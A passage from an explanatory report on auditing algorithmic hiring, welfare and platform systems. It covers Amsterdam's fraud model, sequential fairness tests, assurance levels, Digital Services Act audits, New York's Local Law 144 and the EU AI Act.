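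To correct this, the city reweighted the training data from past investigations. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This made the model less likely to treat inputs correlated with nationality as signs of a problem. In testing, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the city had not tried to correct any other disparity, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

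From June to August 2023, the reweighted model screened all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In late November, the city announced that it would stop using the model.

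The extra investigations probably happened because the model's threshold was too low. More than half the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed, but chance may have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged only a few dozen women and men in three months, a 22% difference could easily arise by chance.

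The model also replaced the manual process entirely during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two over the same period. Earlier figures showed that staff had also wrongly investigated women more often than men, so stopping the model did not necessarily make things better for women. If the city had left a random fifth of applications with its staff, it would have known whether it did. The decision to stop was still sound, because the city had said beforehand that it wanted fewer investigations and better-founded ones, and the pilot delivered neither.

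### Monitoring without constant false alarms

A three-month pilot cannot show what happens in the second year, so someone has to keep measuring. If they run an ordinary significance test every month at the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm even if the system treats both groups equally. Over twelve months of separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If they instead pool all the data so far and test again each month, this chance grows more slowly but still keeps growing.

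The auditor could make each test stricter than the last, for example by starting at a significance level of 2.5% and halving it every month. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%. By the sixth month, however, the level is below 0.1%, so a real problem could continue for a long time before it triggers an alarm.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check after every new decision. She imagines a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the system favours one group. Each round takes one person from each group and updates the stake:

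*K*(*t*) = *K*(*t* − 1) × [1 + *λ* × (*Y*₀ − *Y*₁)]

*K*(*t*) is the stake after round *t*. *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are the two people's outcomes, for example 1 for a favourable rating and 0 for an unfavourable one. The bet, *λ*, lies between −1 and 1, and the auditor must fix it before she sees the outcomes. If both groups have the same chance of a favourable rating, the difference between the outcomes averages zero and she can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of her stake ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*. To keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, she stops and raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20.

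Suppose a hiring tool gives a good rating to 60% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones, and the auditor bets 0.4 on the younger group every time. The first five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Younger applicant | Older applicant | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Not good | 1.40 |
| 2 | Good | Good | 1.40 |
| 3 | Not good | Good | 0.84 |
| 4 | Good | Not good | 1.18 |
| 5 | Good | Not good | 1.65 |

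In 75 rounds she can expect about 27 wins, 12 losses and 36 ties. The stake would then be 1.4^27 × 0.6^12, or 19.2, and the next win would raise it to 26.9 and end the test. If both rates were 50%, 100 rounds would typically bring 25 wins and 25 losses, leaving a stake of 0.013.

As that last figure shows, a gambler who makes a fixed bet would need many wins just to recover her losses if the tool became biased after a long fair period. A fixed bet also detects bias in only one direction. Chugg and colleagues therefore adjust the bet after every round based on earlier results. They compared their test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the ordinary tests in some cases raised false alarms more than half the time. With the halving correction, they were usually slower than the betting test to detect a real gap. The betting test also worked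 when the researchers swapped a fair model for an unfair one after 400 rounds.

Small gaps take much longer to detect, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of rounds. But with enough data, the test will detect a difference too small to matter. The auditor can prevent this by choosing a tolerance, such as two percentage points, and subtracting it from the difference in every round. She then runs one bet in each direction and waits for either stake to reach 40.

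*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) applies the betting approach to many streams of data, as when a vendor serves many employers, and uses the same stopping rule for each stream. An auditor who tests 100 employers separately has to correct for chance findings, as with the pymetrics positions. Raising the threshold from 20 to 2,000 would keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but would slow detection.

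An alarm shows that a gap exists, but not its size or cause. The test also requires recorded outcomes. Ratings are available immediately, but the benefits agency learns that a flag was wrong only after checking the claim, so its alarm would come weeks or months late.

### When an update voids an audit

The betting test can continue through a model update, because its limit on false alarms still holds when the model or the population changes. But a year without an alarm under the old version is weak evidence about the new one, and an auditor has to decide which of her earlier findings still apply.

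If every update voided the whole audit, a vendor might put off fixing a known fault to avoid paying for another one. If the vendor decided which updates were minor, it could call almost anything minor. It makes more sense for the auditor to state in advance which changes cancel which findings:

| Change | Findings that lapse |
|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Everything about scores, errors and outcomes |
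| Training data or weights | Error rates, group comparisons and tests of explanations |
| Threshold or rating scale | Selection and error rates, but not findings about the raw scores |
| A new employer or type of applicant | Error rates and group comparisons, even if the model is the same |
| Review procedure or staff targets | Findings about overrides and final decisions |

When the weights change, the auditor can often avoid repeating the full check. She keeps a set of past applications that the vendor has not seen, runs them through both versions, and counts the decisions that differ. How many differences she can accept depends on how narrowly the old version passed. Suppose it selected 50% of younger applicants and 41% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.82 against a minimum of 0.8. If the update changes the decision for no more than 0.5% of each group, the worst possible result is that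 it selects 50.5% of younger applicants and 40.5% of older ones, which still passes. If it changes 2%, the ratio could fall to 0.75, and she should repeat the comparison on recent applicants. A tool that had passed with a ratio of 0.95 could change much more before she needed to repeat the comparison.

This check depends on knowing that an update has happened. An employer whose hiring tool relies on another company's language model may not be told when that model changes, so its contract should require notice. If the supplier provides the live system's hash, the auditor can also compare it with the one she recorded.

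Audit findings can go out of date even when the system stays the same, because applicants, jobs and benefit rules change. Amsterdam's reweighted model looked fair on old applications but unfair on new ones a short time later. An audit should therefore have an expiry date as well as a list of changes that void it. The date should be earlier for a system whose applicants change quickly.

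## Reporting the findings and following them up

An audit's expiry date is useful only if readers also know what the auditor examined, how, and who paid her. Most readers will never meet her or see her evidence, so they have to judge her work from the report alone.

### What a stranger needs to know

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary for this purpose. It covers six topics: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

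For a hiring tool, the main entries might look like this (all details are invented):

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Résumé matcher 4.2, with the thresholds in force from January to June |
| Scope | Ratings for customer service jobs at one employer, but not interviews or hiring |
| Criterion | An impact ratio of at least 0.8 for applicants aged forty or over, as the vendor's contract requires |
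| Access | The full decision log and four of six recruiters, but not the model's weights |
| Methods | Recalculated the ratio and reran 150 logged decisions |
| Funding | The employer chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee |
| Limits | Ages missing for 12% of applicants |
| Finding | Ratio of 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.90, so the tool met the criterion |
| Redactions | The vendor removed two pages on how the model weighs skills, and no finding depends on them |

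Someone who read only the finding could mistake it for a verdict on the employer's hiring. Readers also need the entry on limits, because the confidence interval accounts for chance but not for the missing ages. If older applicants with low ratings were especially likely to leave their age blank, the true ratio could be below 0.8.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. All seven reports from outside evaluators scored zero on selection and payment. None of the 20 stated what would make its results obsolete. The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the testing, and reporting may have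 improved since. But readers could seldom tell from these reports whether the evaluator had been free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state with high confidence, though not as a guarantee, that the auditee met the criterion in all material respects. For limited assurance, she does less work and concludes only that she found nothing to suggest the auditee had failed to meet it.

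An error is material if it could reasonably change what a reader concludes or decides. In the benefits agency example, the agency said it wrongly investigated no more than 150 people per 10,000 claims, and its records showed 140. If the records missed eleven cases, the error would be only about 0.1% of claims, but the total would rise to 151 and the agency's statement would be false. The auditor should therefore decide before she starts how large an error would be material, and publish that threshold.

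The wording of a clean finding should also reflect the auditor's access. Suppose she can only query a hiring tool, and no rating changes when she changes the names on 500 randomly chosen résumés. She can report that names made no difference in 500 tests of version 4.2, but not that the tool ignores names. With 95% confidence, the true rate of changed ratings could still be as high as 0.6%, or 600 of every 100,000 applicants. She also doesn't know whether the employer uses the version she tested. An auditor who has matched the model to the live decision log can make a claim about what happened to real applicants.

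### Four levels for AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of companies that develop the most capable models:

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What an auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal information, interviews with key staff | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the company conceals |
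| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Partial access to internals, samples of logs, decision and incident records, wider interviews, repeats of some company tests | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties |
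| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the others several million dollars a year.

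Few employers would pay that much to audit one hiring tool, and they may not need to. The levels describe confidence about a whole company, but some findings, such as an impact ratio, require only complete, verified records. It therefore makes sense for auditors of decisions about people to state a level of assurance for each finding.

Brundage and colleagues also want the report to list anything the auditor excluded and why, including refusals of access. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, and the final record should include the company's objections and the auditor's answers.

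### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

More than forty audit reports have been published under the EU's Digital Services Act. They cover how large platforms and search engines moderate content, recommend posts and deliver advertisements. They do not cover decisions about jobs or benefits, but they show what happens when a law requires auditors to publish opinions and companies to reply.

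Article 37 of the act requires each of these services to hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor must assess compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). The process then has three steps:

1. **Opinion:** The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation and gives an overall opinion, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, she must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, as the text of the article quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) requires.
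2. **Reply:** Within a month of receiving the recommendations, the company must report how it has carried them out. If it rejects one, it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures.
3. **Publication:** The company must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential or security-sensitive material from the public version, but regulators receive the full text and the reasons for each removal.

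According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 16 of 19 overall opinions were negative in 2024 and 19 of 23 in 2025. Failing a single obligation is enough for a negative overall opinion. Only 11% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative in 2024 and 6% in 2025, while the positive share rose from 72% to 79%.

These percentages probably overstate the improvement. They exclude the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, and the 2025 figures include four services that were new to the audits. KPMG also audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

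The labels can mislead as well. In the audit report that Google (2025) published for its app store, "negative" could mean full non-compliance, partial non-compliance, or a partial failure that the company had already fixed. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but had the highest share of negative conclusions of any service in 2025. This may be partly because its auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG then counted that opinion once for every obligation in the article.

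The obligation services failed most often in 2025 was telling people who report illegal content what the service decided and how to contest it. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on it. Welfare claimants and job applicants depend on the same kind of notice, and a company can fail to send it even when the decision was right.

Companies were still publishing the 2026 reports at the start of December. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would threaten adults' privacy and drive users to less safe sites. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services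 in August 2026, so future rounds will include a general-purpose chatbot.

### How closely the auditors looked

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work outside financial statements. The standard relies on inspecting documents, watching procedures, interviewing staff, seeking confirmation from outsiders and repeating checks. These methods work better for a payroll system that runs the same way every month than for a recommendation system that keeps learning.

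The act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had confirmed the platform sorted adults from minors "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate. Meta's auditors accepted the age users entered as enough for reasonable certainty, so a child who claimed to be an adult would not count as a minor. Both companies received positive conclusions.

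TikTok's auditors were more open about what they could not establish. They could not get enough evidence that users' choices had changed their recommendations throughout the audit period, and they gave TikTok a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues found more generally that auditors gave negative conclusions when they admitted limitations and positive ones when they made unsupported claims of success. Four reports are too few to show how auditors usually behave, and the confidential versions may contain the missing tests. But readers who compared only the opinions in the public versions would get the wrong impression.

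Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users. An auditor could create accounts that behave like children of different ages and record which advertisements they receive. Such tests can also check a platform's explanations. In earlier research they cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with the reason "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

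Most first-round auditors checked whether the paperwork existed for the broadest duties, which are to assess and reduce risks to society. As an example, Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, cites the rule that a platform must assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not identify any launch that should have triggered an assessment.

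An industry group of audit firms also advised its members to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission was already investigating, which leaves the public with the least information about the obligations of greatest concern to the regulator. The firms argue that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. This is a good reason to state a limitation but a weak reason to withhold a conclusion, because auditors can still report what their own evidence shows.

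### When the auditee rejects the findings

FTI Consulting ignored that advice when it audited X, formerly Twitter, in the first round. It gave X the only negative conclusions that any auditor reached on risk assessment and mitigation. Among other failures, X could not produce the assessment it said it had made of the risks from its use of data. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. It then hired BDO, which followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

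Changing auditors is legal, and some audit laws require it periodically. But nobody publicly retested the failures FTI had found. Albert doubts that audits like these do much to help enforce the risk duties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking other parts of the act, based on its own legal findings.

A recommendation is harder to ignore if the auditor names the person responsible, a deadline and a test. If the benefits agency's appeal letters arrive too late, she could write: "By March 1, the head of appeals will ensure that letters go out within two working days. In June, the auditor will check the posting dates of 200 randomly chosen letters." She should then publish the result, even if the agency did nothing. If the agency has changed auditors, the new one should have to report on every open recommendation.

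### What follows an audit

The best-known evidence that publicity can change a product comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three companies' software for classifying people in photographs as male or female. They tested the software on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

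Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They used the same photographs and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos:

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 | Errors on all photographs, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
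| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved, and they did better than the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. This suggests that being named made a difference, but the comparison is weak. It covers only five companies, and nobody knows whether Amazon and Kairos had also improved since 2017. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so some of their gain may have been specific to that kind of photograph. A stronger follow-up would have added new photographs and measured every company both times.

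In *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues looked at audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, campaign groups, academics and consultancies. They found that only some led to accountability, and connected success with an audit's design, its methods and the institutions around it. This fits the earlier cases, in which American Airlines' rivals could document its biased display but needed a regulator to ban it, and the polluters in Gujarat that cleaned up were mostly those with the most to fear from their regulator.

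Methods matter partly because the auditee will look for a reason to dismiss the result. Diakopoulos points out that the harder an audit's quality is to fault, the less the auditee can dispute what the findings mean for its own accountability. An auditor who discloses a weakness herself also makes it harder for the auditee to present that weakness as a discovery.

### How much to publish

Publication lets people other than the auditee use and check an audit. Solarova and colleagues could compare four audits, and Albert could follow X's change of auditor, only because the law requires companies to publish the reports. Solarova and colleagues still thought confidentiality agreements might make it impossible to interview the auditors.

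Full publication can do harm. A report might reveal a security flaw before the company has fixed it, or identify the only two disabled applicants for a job. Test cases lose much of their value once the vendor has seen them, and a company that cooperates voluntarily may refuse the next audit if the first one embarrasses it.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and senior executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes about redactions. These limits are reasonable for a report that describes how to steal or misuse a model, but too restrictive for most audits of hiring or benefits, where the people affected need the error rates, group comparisons and methods to challenge a decision. The auditor can nearly always publish that information. She can combine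 very small groups, keep her test cases private and give the company a fixed period to repair a security flaw before she describes it.

The risk that companies will stop cooperating is serious where audits are voluntary, and it is the best argument for agreeing on the terms of publication before work begins. It matters much less where the law requires the audit, since a company cannot lawfully opt out. If a company withdraws from a voluntary audit after seeing a draft, the auditor should be free to publish that fact and whatever she had established by then, because otherwise the public will see only the audits that companies liked.

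## What audit laws require and what they have achieved

Companies with something to hide have the most reason to refuse a voluntary audit, but a law can require one. Nearly all the evidence on whether such laws work comes from New York City, which was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems and has enforced its law for more than three years. The EU's rules for AI systems that affect jobs, credit and benefits will not apply until December 2027, and California's two laws on AI auditing date only from September 2026.

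### Which tools New York's law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers and employment agencies from screening people for a job or promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers and agencies must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

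The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer whose recruiters open only the résumés rated "strong" or "good" probably meets the first condition. An employer that used the same software but told its recruiters to give the rating and years of experience equal weight would not need an audit, and its applicants could not tell the difference.

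The job must also be based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The city's guidance excludes tools that search résumé databases or invite people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. A service like Barcelona Activa's, which searches a platform for suitable candidates, might therefore not need an audit in New York, even though its filters determine who gets considered.

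### What the auditor has to calculate

For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, then divides that share by the highest group's share to get the impact ratio.

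The median is convenient because it does not depend on how an employer uses the scores, but for the same reason the required calculation can miss differences in who gets selected. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and these are 150 men and 50 women, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview, but the impact ratio is still 1.0.

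The city's rules include an invented example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, three-quarters of Hispanic men score above the median but only a quarter of Asian women do, a ratio of 0.33. These figures come from 16 men and 12 women, and among 14 groups some large gaps will arise by chance. The rules do not require a significance test or a confidence interval, which would help readers judge the gap. Local Law 144 would not require the employer to repair the tool or stop using it even if the ratio came from a much larger sample. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and DCWP refers complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

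In another of the city's examples, Native American and Alaska Native women are the only combined group with a ratio below 0.8, at 0.79. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could leave out their ratio under the exemption for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The published summary would still have to give the group's number of applicants and selection rate, and a determined reader could work out the ratio from those.

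Auditors may not estimate missing data on race or sex, and must report how many people they left out for this reason. An employer with too little data can pool it with data from other employers, even if they hire for different kinds of job. This pooling can hide disparities, as it would have in the pymetrics data. The employer can also use test data, for which the city sets no standard, though the summary must explain where the data came from. An employer that never asks applicants about race may therefore be able to comply without anyone measuring how its tool treats real applicants of different races.

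The required calculations also leave out age and disability, the tool's error rates, and whether its scores predict success in the job. An auditor may examine more than the law requires, but the client has little reason to pay for the extra work.

### Independence, publication and fines

The rules disqualify an auditor who has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, she also may not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay her, she does not need the city's approval, and she may take a job with her client as soon as the audit ends. Gujarat's pollution auditors worked under stricter rules, and many still reported false readings.

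Employers must post the summary in the jobs section of their website and keep it there for at least six months after they last use the tool. They must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, but a general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available, but Local Law 144 does not require employers to offer one.

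The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The employer is responsible even when only the vendor has the data and technical knowledge needed for an audit.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites in autumn 2023 for the audit reports and notices the law requires. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a patient job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

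| | Employers searched | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law, so these figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

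The sample consisted mostly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. Even where reports existed, they were hard to find. Students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages in their searches, and some published material was in website footers or among unrelated legal notices. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

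Several employers had posted the same report, which left 13 different ones. Of the 386 impact ratios in them, only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, however, people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues that many and perhaps most tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit.

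Selective publication could explain the difference between the reports and the interviews. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year for non-compliance. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to keep a bad result private. One employer had removed its report before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. This suggests selective publication, but the employer may instead have stopped using the tool in New York.

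Pooling is a more innocent explanation, because it can hide disparities even when employers publish every audit. The auditors' estimate is also only an impression, and people who sell audits have some interest in saying that faulty tools are common. Without a random sample of tools, including those whose audits employers kept private, nobody can say how much each explanation contributes.

### The Comptroller checks the city

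The New York State Comptroller later audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies published the results.

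The 17 potential violations may involve fewer than 17 companies, and nobody has established that each one broke the law. The comparison is still useful because it works like the back-checks in Gujarat. Two public bodies reviewed the same cases, and one found far more potential violations than the other. The department had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had offered technical help.

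The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the count is evidence only about the quality of published audits. It leaves out employers that published none, and these may include the worst offenders.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It received only two during the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). In June 2025 DCWP told the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". But the Comptroller's staff found that 75% of their test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

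Better call handling would help only a little. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether the employer used a tool or how much the output counted, so she has nothing specific to report. The small number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence of compliance. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department did have this power. The text of the law does not make enforcement depend on a complaint.

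### What changed in 2026

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify how to complain, check annually whether audits had taken place, and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its own reviews could not have found much evidence of it.

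The department has since become more aggressive. Samuel Levine, who led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has increased the department's budget and staff. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them, although many of the initiatives it describes concern prices and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech on AI around the start of October.

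Council Member Julie Won has proposed an AI oversight office within DCWP, with its own complaints portal. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) lists the bill as in committee. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement could lead more employers to publish audits, but the department cannot make a bad ratio unlawful or add age to the required calculations unless the rules or the law change.

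### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts the main burden on the provider of a system, usually the vendor. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for establishing that the system meets the Act's requirements. These requirements are much broader than New York's and cover data, documentation, accuracy, human oversight and risk management. Lawmakers have postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in hiring, credit and benefits.

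For these systems, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The CE mark on a hiring tool is therefore not evidence that an outsider examined the tool.

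The provider of a biometric system, such as remote facial recognition, can assess the system itself if it has followed harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise, it must get an outside assessment from a notified body. That body examines the provider's quality system and documentation and can run its own tests. It can also obtain the training data and, if other checks prove insufficient, access to the model. Products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws, including many medical devices, still need it.

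Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission proposed a later deadline partly because the standards were delayed. If the standards are vague, a provider that assesses itself against them could comply without measuring the errors that matter most, as the DNA laboratories did.

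Companies have less room to decide that they are exempt under the Act than under New York's law. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, however little weight the employer gives its output. The provider of a tool that rates applicants on their skills and experience would therefore find it hard to claim an exemption.

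| | New York City | EU AI Act, for hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Using a covered tool to assess applicants or candidates for promotion | Putting a system on the market or into service, or substantially changing it |
| Who checks | An independent auditor, whom the employer or vendor can choose and pay | The provider |
| Access | Data from employers or the vendor, with no right to inspect the model | The provider's own files, which regulators can demand |
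| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | An entry in a public EU database, but not the full technical file |
| Duty to repair | None under the audit law | The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation, with each day of use counted separately | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

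New York requires an outside auditor to make a narrow calculation but attaches no consequence to the result. The EU requires a broad check and requires any failure to be fixed, but it lets the company that wants to sell the product do the checking. A better law would require both an outside audit and a fix for any failure it finds.

### Rules for auditors in California

The two laws that California adopted in September 2026 concern those who audit AI systems. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems. AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors, due by 2029. Neither law by itself requires an employer, lender or public agency to have its system audited, so neither has a trigger like those in the table.

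New York has the opposite problem, since it requires audits but keeps no list of auditors. A registry could let clients and regulators see who performs audits and make it easier to trace bad work to the person responsible. But registration does not show that an auditor is competent, and it does not change who chooses or pays the auditor. How much the registry helps applicants and borrowers will depend largely on whether other laws require audits of the systems that affect them.

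### Is this audit-washing?

In 2022 Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu of the German Marshall Fund warned of "audit-washing", in which a weak or poorly defined audit gives false assurance and helps a company avoid scrutiny. This can happen only if a tool passes an audit it should have failed and somebody relies on the result.

Under New York's law, an employer can publish good pooled ratios for a tool that disadvantages one group in particular jobs, or good median ratios for a tool that excludes women from the top scores. There is less evidence that such audits give people false reassurance. Trained students struggled to find the published reports, so job seekers are unlikely to be reassured by them. Employers choosing software may be more likely to rely on a vendor's audit, but neither Wright and colleagues nor the Comptroller tested this.

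Some employers pay for an audit and then hide it because they regard the result as a legal danger, which suggests that even these simple calculations can reveal something awkward. On present evidence, New York's main failure is that the public cannot see most of its audits, if they exist. False assurance could become the bigger problem if stricter enforcement brings more reports without improving what they measure.

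The EU's approach carries a greater risk of audit-washing because the CE mark looks like an outside endorsement. The mark would be less misleading if providers had to state prominently beside it that they had assessed their own systems.

### Do weak first laws lead to better ones?

Defenders of New York's law can argue that a demanding law might have been impossible to carry out in 2021, when there were few AI auditors and no agreed method. The law created demand for audits, and BABL AI wrote its fourteen criteria in response. It also produced public reports that researchers could compare, and a record of failure detailed enough to show legislators what to change. Similarly, Gujarat's system of pollution audits worked badly for years, but it provided the firms, measurements and regulator that made the later reform possible.

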